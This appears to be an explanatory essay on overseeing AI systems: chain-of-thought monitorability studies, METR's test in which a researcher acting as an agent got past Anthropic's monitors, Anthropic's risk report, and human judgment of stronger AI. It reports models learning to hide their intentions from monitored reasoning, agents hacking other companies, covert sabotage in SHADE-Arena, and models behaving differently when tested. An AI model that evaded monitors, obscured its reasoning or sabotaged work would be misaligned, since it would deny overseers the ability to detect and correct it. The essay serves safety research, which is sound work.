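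Explicit reasoning also helps small models catch errors in written solutions, but this monitor was looking for intent, so it only had to notice a stated plan to pass the tests without a correct solution.

A later OpenAI paper, *Monitoring monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), measured how well monitors could detect such behavior across a range of models and tests. Most of the frontier models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. When a weak monitor watched a strong agent, its results improved with more time to reason, and they improved more steeply when it could read the agent's reasoning. A developer can therefore make up for some of a monitor's weakness by letting it think longer, though this gives up some of the weaker monitor's advantage in cost and speed.

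METR found a similar benefit from access to reasoning when it tested monitors already in use. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI agent to test the company's monitoring software. The researcher got past the monitors with modest effort, but METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also seen the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that getting past the monitors would be very hard for current models, which do much of their planning in text that a monitor can read. That conclusion depends on models continuing to need written planning.

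Recent incidents support this. Rein reports that agents pursuing goals their supervisors wouldn't have approved of, such as hacking other companies, left a great deal of evidence in their reasoning and in computer logs. He argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display this evidence as security-critical infrastructure, because a monitor can't be more reliable than the record it reads. These cases can't show how often monitors succeed overall, since people don't know about the incidents that every monitor missed.

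### What makes reasoning readable?

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, divide readability into legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. An agent might write, "The test expects 12, so I will return 12", which is legible. But if the agent chose this shortcut because it noticed that nobody checks the other cases, and didn't write that down, the reasoning has poor coverage.

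The Google DeepMind researchers had a language model score both qualities, after checking that it gave lower scores to reasoning they had deliberately damaged. Several frontier models scored high on difficult benchmarks. The researchers caution that this measures how readable the reasoning is by default, and that developers still need separate tests with models that deliberately try to avoid detection.

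High scores from capable models might suggest that readability comes with capability. To test this, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked both while training two small reasoning models (1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters) on mathematics, code, science and instruction following. The rewards depended only on correct answers and the required format, so nothing directly rewarded readability.

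For most of the tests, the researchers planted hints in questions and had a monitor read the model's reasoning for signs that a hint had influenced the answer. They scored the results as follows:

monitorability = share of influenced cases caught × share of uninfluenced cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% scores 0.60. Flagging everything scores 0, and flipping a coin scores 0.25. The table shows how much monitorability changed, averaged over both models and several kinds of question. The last column compares the later peak with the early one:

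| Training material | Gain in first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain in monitorability came early in training, while the models' ability to solve problems kept improving in most runs. Xiong and colleagues found a weak and inconsistent relationship between the two at different points in training. As the smaller model became more capable, it became easier to monitor on mathematics but often harder elsewhere. The larger model tended to become harder to monitor on mathematics and easier on code as it became more capable. Training only on instruction following made the smaller model easy to monitor but considerably worse at solving problems.

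Other training choices also affected performance and monitorability differently. Doubling the maximum length of the smaller model's responses, from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, slightly improved its performance but lowered its average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. This does not directly contradict OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, because OpenAI varied how long finished models reasoned, while Xiong and colleagues varied the length allowed in training.

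The study also found that both models were harder to monitor on harder problems, which is more worrying for oversight. Xiong and colleagues suggest that when a model can't reliably work out an answer, it may rely on a hint without clearly saying so. If this holds for larger agents, their reasoning will be least informative on the tasks where a weak monitor most needs it.

Xiong and colleagues call capability and monitorability "orthogonal", but the correlations they found changed sign between two small models, which is better evidence for a relationship that depends on the circumstances than for no relationship. The study also doesn't test weak monitors, since its main monitor had 32 billion parameters, many times more than either agent. It does show that the same monitor can do better or worse depending on how the developer trained the agent.

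It is also somewhat unclear what the scores measure. Monitorability rose as the models attended more to the question, and often fell as they attended more to their reasoning when answering, so a model could score well while writing a plausible account that had little effect on its answer. To check, the researchers altered the conclusion of a piece of reasoning and looked at whether the final answer changed to match. The results mostly agreed with the monitorability scores for the larger model, but the agreement varied by subject for the smaller one.

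### When the reasoning tells the monitor less

A monitor's success rate can fall even if the monitor itself stays the same. Suppose a weak monitor catches 90% of misbehavior that the agent's reasoning reveals and 50% of the rest, which it has to infer from actions. A strong monitor catches 92% and 70%. Their overall rates depend on how often the reasoning is revealing:

| Misbehavior revealed in the reasoning | Caught by weak monitor | Caught by strong monitor |
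|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 88% |
| 30% | 62% | 77% |
| 0% | 50% | 70% |

With a readable agent, the weak monitor is only about 6 points behind the strong one, and its lower cost might justify the difference. The gap reaches 20 points when the agent's reasoning reveals nothing. If the actions also look the same as good behavior, the visible evidence limits even the strong monitor.

Training can cause such a change. Baker and colleagues found that rewarding a model for reasoning that satisfied a monitor could teach it to leave its intentions out of that reasoning while it continued to misbehave. Weak judges face the same problem in reward training, but here the developer also loses a source of evidence. Developers can avoid this by keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward, but they then give up a direct way to penalize bad intentions.

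Anthropic has had difficulty keeping monitoring separate from training. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company disclosed in its August 2026 report that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier for its higher-risk training environments, which the company modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade monitoring.

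Developers may also be able to make reasoning more informative. Xiong and colleagues added a final stage of instruction-following training to models that had already been trained on everything else, and peak monitorability rose from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model and from 0.54 to 0.64 for the larger one. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trains models directly for monitorability. As with debate, a developer who does this needs to check the result with a monitor that wasn't used in training.

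### Anthropic's case and METR's review

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. The assessment covers the period to 15 July. Its central claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they could deliberately undermine oversight without being noticed. Much of the remaining argument depends on this claim, because a lack of alarming evidence is reassuring only if such evidence would probably have been found.

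Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden fault. If monitoring would expose such a fault 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1%. If monitoring would expose it only half the time, the chance is still about 5%. A developer who overestimates the monitor in this way would underestimate the risk about fivefold.

When harm is reversible, Anthropic expects a misaligned model to attempt it several times. It argues that many attempts would occur where monitoring is in place, and that monitors would probably detect at least one in time for the company to act. Repeated attempts make even a mediocre monitor useful. For example, a monitor with an independent 30% chance of detecting each attempt has a 97% chance of catching at least one in ten. But it may miss all ten if it has a blind spot or if they happen where there is no monitoring.

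According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's offline monitoring did not yet include all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. The company later said it had expanded this monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a larger gap in another safeguard. Filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, so using a more capable model as the filter would have made no difference.

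In an earlier review of Anthropic's assessment of a previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) considered the risk very low but not negligible, and found some of the supporting claims weak. Its October review of the August report was more critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

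The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it on that report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change before publication.

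Anthropic acknowledges some of the same uncertainty. It says its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. Either would undermine the reason METR found most persuasive for thinking the risk was low. If a monitor is adequate for today's agents because they can't yet do much harm or hide it well, it may be inadequate for later agents, even if it catches the same share of test cases.

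## When are people good judges of systems that outperform them?

Alerts from monitors eventually go to people, who may know much less about the task than the agent does. In *Politics*, Aristotle considers whether people can judge a skill they lack when he asks whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and hold them to account. He reports the objection that only physicians should judge physicians, because the best judge of whether a doctor healed a patient properly is someone who could have done the healing.

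Aristotle argues that makers aren't always the best judges of what they make. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook. He adds that an intelligent person who has studied medicine can judge it as well as a practicing doctor. He also thinks a crowd of ordinary people may judge music and poetry better than one expert, because each person understands a different part, though he doubts that this is true of every crowd.

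### What living in a house reveals

After a winter in a new house, the owner knows that the stairs are too steep and the kitchen is too dark. The builder may disagree, but the owner is the authority on what the owner wants. The owner also wants safe wiring, but could live there comfortably for ten years without learning that the wiring behind the kitchen wall is faulty. That is a technical question, and an electrician who has never lived in the house is a better judge of it. Aristotle's other examples have the same limit. A pilot notices heavy steering but not rot inside the rudder, and a guest can't taste the bacteria that will make everyone ill the next day.

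A shopkeeper who has an AI agent build an online store can tell whether the checkout page is confusing, but not whether the site stores card numbers safely.

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), argues that people are by definition more accurate than AI systems about what people prefer, a point much like Aristotle's. This gives people a lasting role in setting the standard, but it doesn't help them tell whether the work meets that standard when they can't see the failure.

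Two other studies of human judgment fit this distinction. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026), people judged detailed plans by AI agents, and groups of three correctly judged 90% of the unsafe ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), people judged cases from SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents may secretly sabotage their work. People were right on only 42% of these cases, compared with 58% for the model GPT-5 mini. The two studies' tests differ in other ways too, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

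Aristotle was partly right about crowds, since majority votes can be more accurate than individual judgments. When Jain and colleagues had people check facts, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%. Across Xu and colleagues' tests, voting raised accuracy from 43.5% to 49.9%. The AI systems still did better, with 87.7% in the first study and 68.9% in the second. Voting removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but it can't reveal a defect that nobody can see, and it didn't help on SHADE-Arena.

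### Choosing between experts without being one

A homeowner who can't judge wiring may still judge electricians well. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the layperson can't check it and exoteric if the layperson can. Most of what experts argue about is esoteric, so the layperson needs other evidence, and Goldman considers five kinds.

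A novice can judge rival experts partly by how they argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman treats quick, smooth replies as a much weaker sign, because people can learn to sound polished. Smoothness is nearly useless as a sign with a language model, which writes fluently whether or not it is right. An unanswered objection is more informative, but only if the opponent is capable enough to raise good objections, which is why debate uses two strong models arguing against each other.

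Agreement among experts is also evidence, but only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a claim. X's belief multiplies the odds that the claim is true by:

P(X believes it, if true) / P(X believes it, if false)

Y's belief then multiplies them by:

P(Y believes it, if X does and it is true) / P(Y believes it, if X does and it is false)

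If X accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, X's belief raises the chance that a claim is true from 50% to 80%. If Y is equally accurate, independent of X, and also believes the claim, the chance rises to 94%. But if Y believes whatever X believes, the chance stays at 80%. It also stays at 80% if Y copies X only some of the time, as long as Y is as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right. Agreement among copies of one AI model similarly adds little evidence, and even models from different companies share many mistakes.

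Credentials, such as degrees and professional ratings, are judgments by other experts. AI systems have benchmark scores and outside evaluations instead. These are useful, but a good exam result is weaker evidence of a model's overall ability than of a person's. The exam's designers could assume that a person who passes also has ordinary human abilities, while an AI system may do brilliantly on the exam and fail at something simple.

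Interests can distort what experts say. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A layperson can find out what an AI system's developer stands to gain, but can't easily find out whether training has rewarded the system for pleasing people or given it aims of its own.

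Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a layperson has for judging the expert. Few people today can predict whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can see that it works again. This evidence works best for AI systems, because a model can answer thousands of questions with known answers in a day. But a layperson may never see a hidden security flaw. A track record also loses value when the developer replaces the model, or if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

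In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) objects that laypeople need expertise to apply Goldman's criteria well. In disputes over climate change, both sides can offer replies that sound convincing to an outsider, and a well-prepared debater can outshine a real expert. People who reject the scientific consensus often say that it results from groupthink. To answer them, a layperson would have to know how much scientists in that field should rely on each other. All scientists rely on colleagues, usually with good reason, but how much they should do so varies by field.

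Levy accepts that the criteria are sensible and that people use them, but he argues that people can only use them to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. The criteria therefore help only people who began with reliable sources. For example, someone who trusts METR can use its reviews to judge Anthropic's safety claims, but first needs a reason to trust METR.

Levy's objection seems weakest when anyone can see the track record. Even then, someone has to decide which past successes resemble the present case. A model that has answered 10,000 medical exam questions correctly may be unreliable about a patient with several interacting illnesses, and judging how different those tasks are takes medical knowledge.

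### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

A layperson could instead try to check the AI's claims directly. Recchia and colleagues, who reanalyzed an earlier sandwiching experiment, tested this with 106 UK freelancers. Each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 had answered 36 of them correctly, and participants knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

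For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave final estimates. Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have been right 75% of the time, so participants did no better after about 16 hours of research each than they would have by deferring to the model.

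Researching GPT-4's answers made participants in both groups more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was somewhat informative, but it should have lowered their confidence in the wrong answers. Many participants took not finding contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct".

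This reasoning can be sound, but as with monitoring, finding nothing is reassuring only if the search would probably have exposed a mistake. People who don't know a field are likely to overestimate how well they searched. GPT-4's list was a poor guide too. For the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer.

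Recchia and colleagues stress that their null result applies to simple methods and questions with two possible answers. It provides little evidence about debate or other more elaborate kinds of oversight, and expert judges might do better. They designed the study to detect an improvement of about four questions out of 48, so it could have missed a smaller one. The list appeared to hurt performance in the first of two waves of participants (72% compared with 74%), but not in the second.

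The experiment also casts doubt on a common suggestion for preventing undue deference, which is to have people commit to their own opinion before they see the AI's answer. These participants did so every time and still became more confident in wrong answers. However, most knew little about the subject, so they may have had no real opinion to defend.

### What persuasion shows about judgment

An AI system that can argue back is a harder test of human judgment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy proposals by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100 before and after. AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points on average, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people and 8.3 for elite debaters, who included four world champions.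 The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. After further coaching that included practice against the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote almost 300 words per message with practically no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

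The shift in participants' views doesn't show that they judged badly. Most policy questions have no answer key, and a person who learns relevant facts may have good reason to change their mind. Participants were also having a conversation, not checking answers, so the size of the shift doesn't show how often they would approve a faulty answer.

Another result is more relevant to judging. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The correlation is an imperfect measure of how well people spot false claims, because someone can think a claim is mistaken without thinking the speaker made it up, and because an automated system did the fact-checking. Still, it suggests that people can't rely on a general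 impression of honesty to tell when an AI system is giving them false information.

Limiting the length and speed of an AI's arguments is therefore a sensible precaution when a person has to judge them, much like the word limits DeepMind imposed on critics in debate training. The AI's persuasive effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, but that is little help to an overseer who has to decide immediately.

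### Evidence without a verdict

People may judge better when an AI system helps them find evidence than when it argues for a conclusion. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed on the verdict.

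The AI was right more often than people overall, but not on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. There it was right 60.5% of the time, and majority votes by unassisted people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest gave:

87.7% + (280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 89.3%

The researchers then gave people different parts of the fact-checker's output for the uncertain sentences. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers explains that the average result of such help can mislead, because people may do better than they would alone when the AI is right but worse when it is wrong, which is a sign that they trust it too much.

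When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose from 71% to 86% where the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unassisted people where it was wrong. When they saw only search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. In a larger follow-up with this kind of help, majority votes were right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%.

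Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unassisted raters had improved so much that the combined system reached 90.3%. Evidence from the AI no longer made a significant difference, and showing people its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they reported the results, so the combination looks slightly better than it would on new sentences.

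### Why the combination often fails

Xu and colleagues tried a similar combination on a wider range of questions, and it scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. Giving people the cases where an AI is unsure only helps if they do better on those cases than the AI does. They did in DeepMind's study, but in Xu's study they scored 28.4% to the AI's 37.7% on a set of questions where its confidence was lowest.

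Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their score on those questions to 38.3%. But the gain came mainly from questions where the AI was right, so people had mostly become better at accepting correct answers, which a system can do without them. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could have been chance.

The largest of these studies found a more worrying pattern. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning, bias, deception and unsafe actions. They chose material that current models find difficult. The table compares people working alone with people who saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet. Each figure is for the most common answer among three people, and the figures in the first row are calculated from the study's other results:

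| Questions | Working alone | With the AI's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (65% of questions) | 76% | 84% |
| AI wrong (35% of questions) | 37% | 21% |
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The overall score barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. The suggestions were meant to prevent this by offering alternatives in random order, without identifying the AI's top choice. But when that choice was wrong and another suggestion was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test of deception and 16% on a test of emotional understanding.

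Another method split each question into smaller parts and left the uncertain ones to people. It also reduced the share of AI mistakes that people corrected, from 36% to 22%. On one set of questions, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work.

Shi and colleagues caution that they did not show that the help caused these changes. The assistants also lacked the web search that the AI had used to answer some factual questions, which may partly explain why accuracy on one fact-checking set fell by 26 points. Accuracy rose with help in some areas, including by more than 30 points on questions about bias.

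On 12.7% of all questions, people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would therefore have raised the score from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. People's errors were also less correlated with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were with each other (0.60).

The difficulty was knowing when to listen to people. Across 260 combinations of tests, confidence measures and sources of answers, even the best rule for each, chosen after seeing the results, scored an average of 0.3 points below the better source alone. Confidence was too weak a guide to which answers were right. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73 for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and agreement among people had an AUC of 0.64.

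### When do experts add accuracy?

Most participants in these studies were laypeople, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews evidence that even experts often don't know when to overrule an AI. In a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access would have done better by deferring to it.

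Radiologists made a related mistake in a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own opinions. The same shadow may mislead both a radiologist and an AI that read the same X-ray, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, as in Goldman's example of the guru.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 analysis of 106 experiments found that people with AI help did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Recchia and colleagues add that the combination typically beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. The average shortfall also disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

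Human review can still be useful when an AI is better at the task than the reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who reviewed requests for a default judgment, a ruling that a court can make when the defendant doesn't respond. The AI beat unassisted people on every legal requirement they checked, but people assisted by the AI generally did better than either the AI or unassisted people. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, possibly because the task consisted of specific requirements that they could check one at a time.

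Whether an expert adds accuracy depends on how many AI mistakes the expert corrects and how many right answers the expert spoils:

change = (AI's mistakes × share corrected) − (AI's right answers × share spoiled)

Suppose an expert corrects 40% of an AI's mistakes and wrongly overrules 5% of its right answers. The table shows the effect on 1,000 cases as the AI improves:

| AI's accuracy | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
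|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 35 | +85 |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| 98% | 8 | 49 | −41 |

The expert goes from very useful to harmful as the AI improves, even though the expert's skill stays the same. To remain useful alongside an AI that is 98% accurate, the expert would have to change fewer than 0.8% of its right answers to wrong ones. This is realistic if the expert overrules the AI only on strong evidence, such as a test result the AI hasn't seen or a quotation that doesn't appear in the source. It is much harder if the expert relies on a general feeling that the answer is wrong.

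An expert facing these odds may approve everything. With the most accurate AI in the table, that expert would score 98% but add nothing. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would rate this expert above one who caught 8 mistakes and spoiled 20 right answers, even if each mistake could have killed a patient and each spoiled answer only led to an unnecessary blood test. To tell whether experts are judging the AI's answers or just deferring to them, the hospital has to measure how they respond when the AI is wrong.
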